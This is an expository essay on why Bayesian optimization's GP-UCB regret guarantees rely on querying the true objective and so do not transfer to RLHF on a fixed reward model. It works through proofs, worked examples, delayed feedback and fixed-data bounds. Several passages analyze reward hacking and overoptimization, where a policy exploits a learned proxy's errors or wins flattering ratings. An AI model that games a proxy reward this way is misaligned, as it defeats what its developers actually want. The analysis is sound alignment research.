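# Why the guarantees of Bayesian optimization depend on querying the true objective

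## What do Bayesian optimization and training on a reward model have in common?

Bayesian optimization finds the best input to an unknown, noisy function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. An engineer fits a statistical model to the evaluations so far, uses it to choose the next input, evaluates the function there, and updates the model. The foundational ideas go back to the 1950s, according to the Dagstuhl seminar report *Bayesian Optimisation*, but the field grew quickly only from about 2010. To train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgments of the model's answers, train another network to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to give answers that the network scores highly.

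In both cases, an optimizer works on a learned model that is easier to evaluate than the true objective. Bayesian optimization has proven guarantees, so anyone who thinks that strong optimization of an uncertain model can be benign can cite it as a working example. The wider dispute is unresolved. The forum post *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* reports and rejects Stuart Armstrong's claim that Bayesian uncertainty about the objective defeats Goodhart's law (the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target).

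### One round of Bayesian optimization

Suppose an engineer wants to find the hottest place in a building with a network of temperature sensors. Activating a sensor drains its battery, so she wants to activate as few as possible. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) uses this example, with data from 46 sensors at Intel Research Berkeley.

Let $f(x)$ be the temperature at location $x$. The function $f$ is the true objective, the one whose value we actually want. A query evaluates the true objective, possibly with noise, at a point the optimizer has chosen. For example, activating the sensor at $x_t$ in round $t$ returns $y_t = f(x_t) + \epsilon_t$, where $\epsilon_t$ is the sensor's error.

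Between queries the engineer relies on a surrogate: a model fitted to past scores of the objective and used in its place to choose the next point. Here the surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives every point a predicted mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. Its main ingredient is a function $k(x,x')$ for how strongly the temperatures at two locations go together. If the prior mean is 0, the prior variance 1 and the noise variance $s^2$, then a single reading $y_1$ at $x_1$ gives

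$$\mu_1(x) = \frac{k(x,x_1)\,y_1}{1+s^2}, \qquad \sigma_1^2(x) = 1 - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{1+s^2}.$$

A neighbouring location takes over most of the reading and loses much of its uncertainty. A distant one stays close to where it began.

The engineer now needs a rule for choosing. Going to the highest mean is too greedy, and Srinivas and colleagues note that it tends to get stuck in local optima. Their rule, GP-UCB, uses the confidence band, the range of the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation that should contain the true objective. GP-UCB queries the point with the highest upper end of the band:

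$$x_t = \arg\max_x \; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

This example of one round uses invented numbers. Temperatures are deviations from the building's average, the noise variance is 0.1, and the band reaches two standard deviations either way. The engineer has read sensor A and got 1.1. Sensor B is next to A (correlation 0.8). Sensor C is at the far end of the building (correlation 0.2 with both).

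| Location | Mean after reading A | Upper end of band | Mean after also reading C | Upper end of band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.59 |
| B | 0.80 | 2.09 | 0.76 | 2.05 |
| C | 0.20 | 2.16 | −0.43 | 0.17 |

GP-UCB selects C, mostly because nobody has measured anything near it. The sensor there returns −0.5. After the refit, the upper end at C drops from 2.16 to 0.17, and the next query goes to B. C is a cold spot, so its high value was in a sense a mistake, but that value led GP-UCB to query C, and the reading corrected it. If the sensor at C were dead and the engineer carried on anyway, the numbers would stay as they were after reading A, and with the same band GP-UCB would select C in every later round.

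Regret is the value lost by querying a point other than the best one. If $x^*$ is the hottest location, the regret in round $t$ is $r_t = f(x^*) - f(x_t)$, and cumulative regret is the sum $R_T = r_1 + \dots + r_T$. If the true values are 1.2 at B, the hottest location, and −0.5 at C, querying C has a regret of 1.7. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how smooth $f$ is, the cumulative regret of GP-UCB very probably stays below a bound that depends on information gain (how much a set of observations reduces uncertainty about the objective). For many common choices of $k$, this bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret $R_T/T$ goes to zero. The best point queried so far has at most the average regret, so its value approaches the maximum.

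Bayesian optimization is "safe" only in the sense that average regret per round goes to zero. The bound applies to the sum of regrets over all rounds, so some early queries can still be very bad. A bad query to a temperature sensor only uses a little battery, but a guarantee about the long-run average is little reassurance when one bad choice could do irreversible damage.

### Basic RLHF

Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of scored attempts, and people score them slowly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) considered direct human scoring too expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead trained a reward predictor on human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long, and used it to score the agents' behavior. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robotics tasks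 with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment.

The version for language models starts with a policy, which is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs. For a fixed prompt, $x$ again stands for the thing chosen, which is now an answer, and $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the starting policy gives it.

Human annotators first compare pairs of answers. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), someone asks who the South African president is. One model's answer is Jacob Zuma. The annotator prefers another model's answer, which is Cyril Ramaphosa with a note that political positions can change.

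The developers then fit a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score outputs. They usually build it from a pretrained language model, with a single number in place of the final output layer. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes the probability that an annotator prefers $x$ to $x'$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(x \succ x') = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(x'))}}.$$

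Equal scores mean even odds of winning the comparison, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training fits the function $r$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the data can determine only the differences between scores. Liu and colleagues call the fitted reward model a "surrogate objective", and it is a surrogate in the sense used above because it stands in for human judgment.

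Last comes policy training, which looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses the same quantity to measure how much optimization has taken place. If the starting policy's answers fall in some set once in a hundred tries, and a developer keeps only those answers, the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6.

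The objective has an exact solution, given in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026). The best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\tau}$. Training therefore multiplies an answer's probability by an amount exponential in its score, so any error in the score is exponentiated too.

In their stylized model of rare bad outputs, good answers are worth 0 and bad ones −1, but the surrogate gives the bad ones +1. If the starting policy produces a bad answer once in a thousand tries, the surrogate's mean squared error on that policy's samples is only 0.004. Training with $\tau = 0.1$ then multiplies the odds of a bad answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so roughly 96% of the trained policy's answers are bad. The numbers are chosen to be dramatic, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* makes the same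 point about reward learning in general, that low error on the data can go with large regret after training.

### The two loops side by side

| | Bayesian optimization | Basic RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True objective | Temperature at a location | How good people judge an answer to be |
| Data | Noisy readings | Comparisons between answers |
| Surrogate | Gaussian process, with a mean and a standard deviation | Reward model, usually with one score and no band |
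| Choice | The location with the highest upper end of the band | The policy with the highest average score after the KL penalty |
| After the choice | A query at the chosen location, then a refit | More training on the same reward model |

Several of these differences are smaller than they look. A comparison is still a noisy evaluation of human judgment, but it measures the difference between two answers instead of the value of one. A policy is a distribution over answers instead of a single point, but we can still ask how high the true objective is on the answers it favors. The missing confidence band matters more, since GP-UCB can't run without one.

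With both sensor C and the rare bad answers, the optimizer chooses a point where the surrogate's value is too high and there is little data. The largest difference is that Bayesian optimization then takes a reading at C, whereas in basic RLHF the reward model scores the bad answers +1 again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe this as the important disadvantage of collecting preferences only once, because the trained policy produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In each iteration of their experiments, they obtained preference labels on answers to 1,000 instructions, then trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

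The word "query" can hide the difference between evaluating the true objective and evaluating a surrogate for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking as optimization that "queries the proxy reward" in regions the preference data barely constrain. Training queries this surrogate at every step, thousands of times in all, but querying it again at a point where it is wrong returns the same wrong number.

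*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes online optimization, where new scores of the true objective arrive during the run, from offline optimization, where all the scores arrive beforehand. It calls offline optimization a "zero-round" version of the online process. Bayesian optimization is online by construction. Basic RLHF is offline, but developers also run it in other ways, and Christiano and colleagues already collected comparisons throughout training.

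The two methods also differ in the purpose of the choice. Picking an option because its value is overestimated can be a decent way to learn its real value, as *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning* observes, but it is generally a bad way to make a decision. An engineer who queries C is running an experiment and doesn't have to use C afterwards, whereas developers usually intend to use the policy they train.

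Overoptimization occurs when further training raises the reward model's score while the true objective falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the term for optimizing too far against "static learned models", which stay fixed during the optimization. Overoptimization differs somewhat from overfitting. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, says that an overfitted model gets worse on held-out examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy really has improved at its task, which was to score well on the reward model. He concludes that the problem is measurement, not generalization. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a generalization problem because the reward model has to score answers from a distribution it wasn't trained on. The two accounts are largely compatible, since the policy has learned its target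 well, and that target is a reward model used outside the range of its data. They differ over errors in the human judgments themselves, which would remain even if the reward model predicted those judgments perfectly.

### The argument as premises

Written out, the argument that the guarantee does not carry over looks like this:

1. Bayesian optimization and basic RLHF both choose by optimizing a surrogate fitted to limited data about the true objective.
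2. Every such surrogate has errors, and strong optimization favours points where the surrogate's value is too high.
3. In Bayesian optimization the true objective scores every chosen point, and the proof that regret per round goes to zero depends on those scores.
4. In basic RLHF the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, and no score from the true objective corrects it at the outputs the policy has moved to.
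5. Nothing else available in basic RLHF, such as better uncertainty estimates or a more cautious objective, gives the same guarantee without new scores.

The regret guarantee of Bayesian optimization does not apply to a policy trained on a fixed reward model, and the success of Bayesian optimization is not evidence that such training is harmless.

Training on a fixed reward model lacks the guarantees of Bayesian optimization, but it doesn't always go wrong. A short run with a high $\tau$ stays near the starting policy, where the reward model has data. We need experiments to find out how soon the true objective starts to fall, and how far.

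Premises 1 and 4 are close to descriptions of the two methods. Premise 2 is a tendency, and its strength depends on where the surrogate's errors lie. If the surrogate erred only by scoring options too low, the optimizer would mostly miss good ones. Premise 3 is a claim about a proof, so anyone can check it line by line. The argument depends most on premise 5, which is also the easiest to doubt. Armstrong's claim would apply to this premise, since a surrogate with well-calibrated uncertainty might steer the optimizer away from the surrogate's errors without any new scores.

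Developers could fill in the missing scores by asking people to rate the policy's new outputs during training, but this works only if the ratings measure the true objective. The sensor example makes this condition easy to overlook, because a thermometer in the right room does measure temperature, with some noise. A person may give a higher rating to a more confident or flattering answer, and if the developers want a correct answer, that rating measures a different function.

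## Where does the proof of the regret bound use the true objective?

According to premise 3, the regret bound depends on scoring every point the optimizer chooses with the true objective. The proof is short enough to check this line by line. Srinivas and colleagues start with the simplest case, a finite set $D$ of options such as the 46 sensors. They assume that $f$ is a random draw from the same Gaussian process the engineer starts with.

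Pick an acceptable probability of failure $\delta$, say 0.1, and set

$$\beta_t = 2\log\frac{|D|\,\pi^2 t^2}{6\delta}.$$

The theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the cumulative regret of GP-UCB satisfies

$$R_T \le \sqrt{C_1\, T\, \beta_T\, \gamma_T}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1+1/s^2)},$$

for every number of rounds $T$ at once. Here $s^2$ is the noise variance, and $\gamma_T$ is the largest information gain that any $T$ queries could produce. $\beta_T$ grows only logarithmically, so if $\gamma_T$ also grows slowly, the right-hand side grows little faster than $\sqrt{T}$ and the average regret goes to zero.

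*Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Desautels, Krause and Burdick, 2012) breaks the proof into three claims: the confidence band contains the true objective, the width of the band at the chosen point limits the regret in that round, and the widths shrink fast enough.

### The band contains the true objective

Given the readings before round $t$, the Gaussian process assigns $f(x)$ at each option $x$ a normal distribution with mean $\mu_{t-1}(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$. A normal variable is more than $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $e^{-\beta_t/2}$. The probability that $f$ lies outside the band at any of the $|D|$ options in round $t$ is therefore at most $|D|e^{-\beta_t/2}$, which equals $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$ for this choice of $\beta_t$. These bounds sum to $\delta$ over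 all rounds, because $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. So the band contains $f$ at every option in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$.

This makes the band wide. With 46 sensors and $\delta = 0.1$, it extends 3.6 standard deviations on either side of the mean in round 1 and 5.3 in round 46. Srinivas and colleagues got better results in simulations after dividing $\beta_t$ by 5, but the theorem doesn't cover the narrower band.

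This step uses the true objective through the values of the readings. The normal distribution for $f(x)$ is correct because each $y_i$ is $f(x_i)$ plus noise. If the readings came from another source, the formulas would still return a mean and a standard deviation, but there would be no reason to expect $f$ to lie near that mean.

### The width of the band limits the regret

GP-UCB chooses the option $x_t$ with the highest upper end. That upper end is at least as high as the one at the best option $x^*$, which in turn is at least $f(x^*)$, because the band contains $f$ there too:

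$$\mu_{t-1}(x_t) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t) \;\ge\; \mu_{t-1}(x^*) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x^*) \;\ge\; f(x^*).$$

At the chosen option, $f(x_t)$ is at least the lower end of the band, $\mu_{t-1}(x_t) - \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. Subtracting gives

$$r_t = f(x^*) - f(x_t) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t).$$

GP-UCB can therefore lose a lot only at an option about which the surrogate is very uncertain.

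This step doesn't require a new evaluation of the true objective. The same inequality holds for a single choice from a fixed set of data, as long as the confidence band is valid. But the band may be wide, and without new evaluations it never narrows. The bound on cumulative regret is then $T$ times the width (or more, since $\beta_t$ grows), so the bound on average regret doesn't fall.

### Readings at the chosen points narrow the band

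Before the engineer sees the reading $y_t$, it is uncertain for two reasons. The value $f(x_t)$ has variance $\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)$, and the sensor's error has variance $s^2$. The information that the reading gives about $f$ is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the whole reading minus the entropy of the error alone:

$$\tfrac12\log\!\big(2\pi e\,(\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)+s^2)\big) - \tfrac12\log(2\pi e\,s^2) = \tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)}{s^2}\right).$$

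Adding this up over all rounds gives the information gain $I_T$ of the $T$ readings. Multiplying both sides by 2 removes the factor of one half:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \log\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)}{s^2}\right) = 2 I_T.$$

This identity is central to the proof. When GP-UCB queries an option with a wide band, it might incur a large regret, but the reading also gives a lot of information. The total information available is limited, so the total regret is limited too.

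The rest is algebra. The prior variance is at most 1, so $\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)$ never exceeds 1. On that range the logarithm lies above the straight line between its endpoints, which means that $\log(1+\sigma^2/s^2) \ge \sigma^2\log(1+1/s^2)$. Squaring the limit on $r_t$ and adding up the rounds then gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T r_t^2 \;\le\; 4\beta_T\sum_{t=1}^T\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t) \;\le\; \frac{8\,\beta_T\, I_T}{\log(1+1/s^2)} \;\le\; C_1\beta_T\gamma_T.$$

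The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $R_T^2 \le T\sum r_t^2$, and taking the square root completes the proof. For continuous inputs, Srinivas and colleagues use a larger $\beta_t$ and a grid that gets finer every round, which adds 2 to the bound.

Here the proof uses the location of each query. Each term in the sum is the standard deviation at $x_t$, the option GP-UCB chose in round $t$, and it belongs in the sum because the engineer took a reading there. If she instead kept rereading sensors she already knew well while the optimizer moved on to unfamiliar ones, she would get some information from each reading, but the band at the options where she incurs regret would stay as wide as before.

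The proof thus uses the values of the readings to keep the band valid, and their locations to make it narrow. In a Gaussian process, the standard deviation depends only on the locations of the readings, while the mean also depends on their values. Entering an arbitrary number as a reading at an option therefore narrows the band there, even though the band may no longer be valid.

### How fast the information runs out

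The theorem is useful only if $\gamma_T$ grows much more slowly than $T$. Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, works out the extreme case in which every query goes to the same point. The information gain is then $\frac12\log(1+T/s^2)$. With a noise variance of $s^2 = 0.25$, the gain is 0.8 after one query, 3.0 after a hundred and 5.3 after ten thousand.

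Spreading the queries out yields more information, but if $f$ is smooth, a reading close to earlier ones adds little. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) derives growth rates for the most common kernels (the usual name for the function $k$). For the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, $\gamma_T$ grows at most like $(\log T)^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, it grows roughly like $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, where a higher $\nu$ means a smoother function.

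The input dimension makes a big practical difference. With $\nu = 2.5$ and ten dimensions, the bound on average regret falls like $T^{-1/6}$, ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes 64 times as many queries. The guarantee still holds in the long run, but few people could make enough queries to benefit from it.

These rates are worst cases over all placements of the queries, and GP-UCB does better. Iwazaki shows that if the function is smooth enough, GP-UCB's cumulative regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, with high probability, because its queries end up clustered around the best point, where there is little left to learn. In a one-dimensional simulation with 200 queries, the information gain after about round 30 grew much as it would if every query had gone to a single point. The proof of the sharper bound analyzes where the queries land in more detail, so it depends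 on them at least as much as the original proof does.

### The guarantee covers points that someone has tested

The best queried point has at most the average regret, so the guarantee applies to a point the engineer has already measured. She may not know which point that is, because the readings are noisy and nobody observes the regret itself. But she doesn't have to rely on the surrogate's prediction at a point she hasn't measured.

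A policy trained on a fixed reward model is in the opposite position, because when training stops, no person has scored its answers.

Besides its assumption about the queries, the theorem assumes that the engineer knows the right kernel and noise level. One version also assumes that $f$ is a draw from the corresponding Gaussian process. Another instead assumes a bound on the norm of $f$, which measures how rough $f$ is relative to the kernel. Neither version implies the other. The first covers most functions drawn from the process but may fail for the one at hand, while the second covers every function whose norm is within the bound.

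The bounded-norm version also shows how the optimizer's own choices make it harder to keep the band valid. An option that happens to get a lucky reading attracts more queries, so the choice of points depends on the earlier noise. Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning*, compare the band multipliers that the two situations require. If $M$ is the limit on the norm, then

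$$M + \sqrt{2\log(2|D|/\delta)}$$

is enough when the points don't depend on the noise, whereas points chosen from earlier readings need

$$M + \sqrt{2\gamma_{t-1} + 2\log(1/\delta)},$$

which keeps growing along with the information gain. The dependence is easy to overlook. Takeno and colleagues point to a 2024 proof of a better bound for GP-UCB that appears to be wrong because it treats the noise as independent of quantities that depend on the chosen points.

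Their own solution is to split each reading $y_t$ in two. The algorithm draws an artificial error $\xi$ with the same variance as the sensor's error, and records both $y_t+\xi$ and $y_t-\xi$. If the noise is Gaussian, the errors in the two copies are independent. The algorithm uses one copy to choose the next query and the other to build the band from which it recommends an option. Each copy has twice the noise variance, but the band no longer needs the extra width. Splitting makes better use of real readings but doesn't reduce the need for them, since every split starts from a new $y_t$.

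In every version, the noise must average to zero given everything that came before. A sensor with a random error satisfies this condition, but human ratings may not, as a later section discusses.

### An example with two options

Suppose there are two options, A and B, unrelated to the earlier sensors. The noise variance is 0.25, and the band extends two standard deviations above and below the mean. The surrogate gives A a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, but A's true value is 0. It gives B a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and B's true value is 1. A reading of one option gives no information about the other. Suppose also that every reading happens to equal the true value, although the surrogate still allows for noise.

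The surrogate overestimates A by two standard deviations, which puts the true value at the lower edge of the band. The upper ends are 4.0 for A and 1.2 for B, so GP-UCB chooses A. With this noise variance, a reading has four times the weight of the initial estimate of A. After one reading of 0, the mean is $(2 + 4\times 0)/5 = 0.4$ and the variance is $1/5$. The upper end at A is now 1.29, still above B's 1.2, so GP-UCB chooses A again. After a second reading of 0, it drops to 0.89, and GP-UCB chooses B.

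The two rounds at A each had a regret of 1, so the cumulative regret is 2. It stays at 2 as long as GP-UCB keeps choosing B, so the average regret after 100 rounds is 0.02. (With the theorem's slowly growing multiplier, GP-UCB would occasionally recheck A.) If A gave no readings, like the dead sensor in the earlier example, GP-UCB would choose it every round, and the cumulative regret after 100 rounds would be 100.

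Suppose now that nobody measures A, but someone enters the surrogate's own prediction of 2 as if it were a reading.

| Readings entered for A | Standard deviation | Mean, true readings | Upper end, true readings | Mean, predictions fed back | Upper end, predictions fed back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 2.00 | 2.67 |

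The standard deviation falls just as it does with true readings, because it depends only on where the readings are taken. But the mean stays at 2. After one round the band runs from 1.11 to 2.89 and no longer contains the true value, which lies 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. The upper end at A falls toward 2 but stays above B's 1.2, so the optimizer chooses A in every later round.

After four rounds of this, the formula $2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$ limits the regret to 0.97, while the actual regret is 1. The formula for information gain gives 1.4, though we have learned nothing about A. The algebra in the proof is still valid, but the band does not contain $f$, so the result does not apply to the true objective.

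Basic RLHF roughly matches the case without readings, since the reward model doesn't change while the policy trains. Fitting a new reward model to labels produced by the old one would be closer to the cases in the two right-hand columns.

### Greedy choice against exploration

A third option, C, has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a true value of 2. C is the best of the three, and the surrogate underestimates its value by as much as it overestimates A's.

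Suppose an optimizer always picks the option with the highest mean and gets a true reading each time. It starts with A, whose mean drops to 0.4 after one reading, and then moves to B, whose readings confirm its mean of 1. Because C's mean is 0, the optimizer never tries it and loses 1 in every round from then on.

GP-UCB also starts with A. A's upper end then falls to 1.29, below C's 2.0, so GP-UCB queries C next. The reading of 2 raises C's mean to 1.6 and its upper end to 2.49. GP-UCB keeps querying C, and its cumulative regret stops growing at 2.

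Querying the true objective corrects overestimates at the points an optimizer chooses, even if the optimizer is greedy and only follows the mean. Correcting underestimates requires exploration, because a greedy optimizer tends not to query the points that the model underestimates.

The greedy optimizer gets stuck at B because the surrogate predicts B's value correctly. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) define a decoy as a function that the optimizer's assumptions allow and whose best option is not the best under the true function but has the same value under both. In the example, the function with values 0, 1 and 0 at A, B and C is a decoy. The optimizer can't distinguish it from the true function however many times it queries B, because both functions equal 1 there.

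For problems with finitely many possible functions, Slivkins and colleagues prove that whether their greedy algorithm succeeds depends on whether there is a decoy. The algorithm starts with some initial data, then repeatedly fits the function with the smallest squared error and picks that function's best option. Its regret grows only logarithmically if there is no decoy. If there is one and the algorithm starts with a single reading per option, it has a positive chance of getting stuck on the decoy forever.

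That chance can be tiny, and greedy choice does work in some settings. For example, if the values of two options add up to a known number, measuring one reveals the other. Greedy choice can also succeed when circumstances vary enough between decisions to provide the exploration. But Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy choice fails on almost all instances of several standard problems, including those where the value is a linear function of the option.

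Policy training on a reward model is greedy in this sense, since it follows a single score and adds no bonus for uncertainty. Overoptimization comes from overestimates, though, rather than from a lack of exploration. In the example, the greedy optimizer corrected its overestimate in one round because it received a true reading. Without readings, an exploration bonus can do harm, because it raises the scores of unchecked options like A. The next section covers how best to choose among A, B and C from fixed data.

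One reading was enough because A was a single option. Suppose the choice were instead between B and a thousand unrelated options just like A, with no C. GP-UCB would make 2,000 queries, two for each of the thousand, before settling on B, while a greedy optimizer would query each once. If the thousand options were closely related, a few readings could correct them all. Information gain measures this difference, which matters a lot for language models because the number of possible answers is enormous. Real scores help quickly only if the surrogate generalizes well from the answers people have scored to the ones they haven't.

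### Late scores

So far we have assumed that each score arrives before the next choice, but in real experiments it often doesn't. A laboratory may run ten experiments at once, and a clinical trial may take months to produce results. If the guarantee required an immediate score after every choice, it would apply to very few practical problems, and the contrast with RLHF would be less informative.

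If GP-UCB chose a batch of queries all at once, it would pick A every time, because nothing changes between choices. *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs in Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Desautels, Krause and Burdick, 2014), the longer version of the batch paper, solves this with provisional observations. Its algorithm, GP-BUCB, treats each pending query as if it had already returned the surrogate's current mean. This leaves the mean unchanged but lowers the standard deviation at the pending point and at related ones, so the algorithm chooses points elsewhere for the rest of the batch. When the real scores arrive, they replace the provisional ones.

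This is the same operation that ruined the band in the example above, and Desautels and colleagues call the result "overconfident". They compensate by widening the band. At any option $x$, the ratio between the standard deviation from real scores alone and the one that also counts the provisional scores is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{real}}(x)}{\sigma_{\text{provisional}}(x)} = \exp\big(I_{\text{pending}}(x)\big),$$

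where $I_{\text{pending}}(x)$ is the information about $f(x)$ that the pending scores will provide when they come in. If this never exceeds some constant $c$, then multiplying the width of the band by $e^c$ is enough to make it valid again. The regret bound also grows by a factor of $e^c$.

In the three-option example, a batch of two has at most one pending score, which can provide at most $\frac12\log 5 \approx 0.8$ units of information. So $e^c = \sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, and the band multiplier goes from 2 to 4.47. GP-BUCB chooses A first. After the provisional reading of 2, A's widened band runs from 0 to 4, as it did at the start, and contains the true value again. C's upper end is now 4.47, above A's 4.0, so GP-BUCB chooses C second. When the two scores come back, a single update lowers the surrogate's estimate for A and raises its estimate for C.

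With the simplest general choice of $c$, the factor $e^c$ grows at least in proportion to the batch size, which can be a problem for large batches. Desautels and colleagues avoid this with an initial phase that takes readings where the surrogate's uncertainty is highest. After that phase, no further batch can add much information, and the factor is a constant independent of batch size, about 2.1 for a linear kernel.

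In the 2012 experiments, which used batches of ten, waiting for scores did little harm. On functions drawn from a known Gaussian process, ordinary GP-UCB was ahead until the first batch of scores came in, and after that GP-BUCB performed about as well. GP-BUCB did better on recordings of leg muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, where the goal was to find the best pair of electrodes. It converged on the best pair in around 40% of runs, while GP-UCB did so in only 18 of 100 and never tried that pair in the other 82, despite making 200 queries in each. Desautels and colleagues attributed the difference to the extra exploration GP-BUCB did early in the run because scores were missing. The result also shows how far performance in practice can fall short of a long-run guarantee. The data had many local peaks, and the kernel came from measurements made two days earlier, so the assumption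 of a known kernel was at best approximately true.

More recent work has reduced the theoretical cost of delay further. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, study a method that draws a random function from the surrogate's distribution and queries that function's highest point. The randomness keeps pending queries apart without any provisional scores. Suppose the latest $Q$ scores are always missing. Earlier bounds for this method multiplied the regret by a factor that grew with $Q$. Takeno and Iwazaki prove, without an initial phase, that the delay only adds a term. For the squared exponential kernel, expected regret is at most of order

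$$Q(\log Q)^{d+1} + \sqrt{T(\log T)^{2d+3}}.$$

The term with $Q$ doesn't depend on $T$, so over a long enough run a fixed delay adds almost nothing to the average regret per round. *Bayesian Optimization under Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Verma, Dai and Low, 2022) gives algorithms whose average regret still goes to zero when scores arrive after random delays, as they do in clinical trials and online recommendations.

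But the scores do have to arrive during the run. If $Q$ is as large as $T$, none do, and the first term of the bound alone exceeds the number of rounds. The regret in any one round is bounded anyway, so such a bound guarantees nothing. GP-BUCB has the same problem. With $n$ scores pending at option A, the band has to be $\sqrt{1+4n}$ times as wide, which is 6.4 times for ten pending scores and 200 times for ten thousand. This widening exactly cancels the narrowing from the provisional scores, so the valid band at A stays as wide as it was at the start until a real score arrives.

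Delay alone therefore doesn't distinguish RLHF from Bayesian optimization. Developers who train for thousands of steps and then collect new ratings are doing something like Bayesian optimization with a very large batch. But in basic RLHF, developers never update the reward model with ratings of the trained policy's answers, so the delay lasts for the whole run.

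## What can be guaranteed when the data are fixed?

An engineer who can take no more readings still has to choose a location. Her possible loss depends on how much functions that fit her readings equally well can differ. When the readings have no noise, there is an exact formula for this difference. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work by Weinberger and Golomb from 1959.

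### Two functions that fit the same data

Suppose the engineer knows the exact values $y_i = f(x_i)$ at $n$ locations, and knows that the norm of $f$ (its roughness relative to the kernel) is at most $M$. Without some such limit she could guarantee nothing, because $f$ could take any value between the readings. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the measured locations, and $k_x$ the vector of kernel values between $x$ and each of them. The function with the smallest norm that passes through all the readings is

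$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top K^{-1}y, \qquad \|\mu\|^2 = y^\top K^{-1}y.$$

It is also the mean of the Gaussian process when the noise is zero. The variance is $\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top K^{-1}k_x$.

Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, give a short derivation of the largest possible error. Take an unmeasured location $x$ and imagine that its value is $v$. The smallest-norm function through the readings and this extra point has squared norm

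$$\|\mu\|^2 + \frac{(v-\mu(x))^2}{\sigma^2(x)}.$$

When $v = f(x)$, the true objective passes through all these points too, so its squared norm is at least this large. It is also at most $M^2$. Rearranging gives

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)| \;\le\; \sigma(x)\sqrt{M^2 - \|\mu\|^2}.$$

The square root is the roughness the limit still allows after the function has fitted the readings. The other factor, $\sigma(x)$, depends only on where the readings were taken. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) interprets it without probability, as the largest error interpolation can make at $x$ for any function with norm at most 1.

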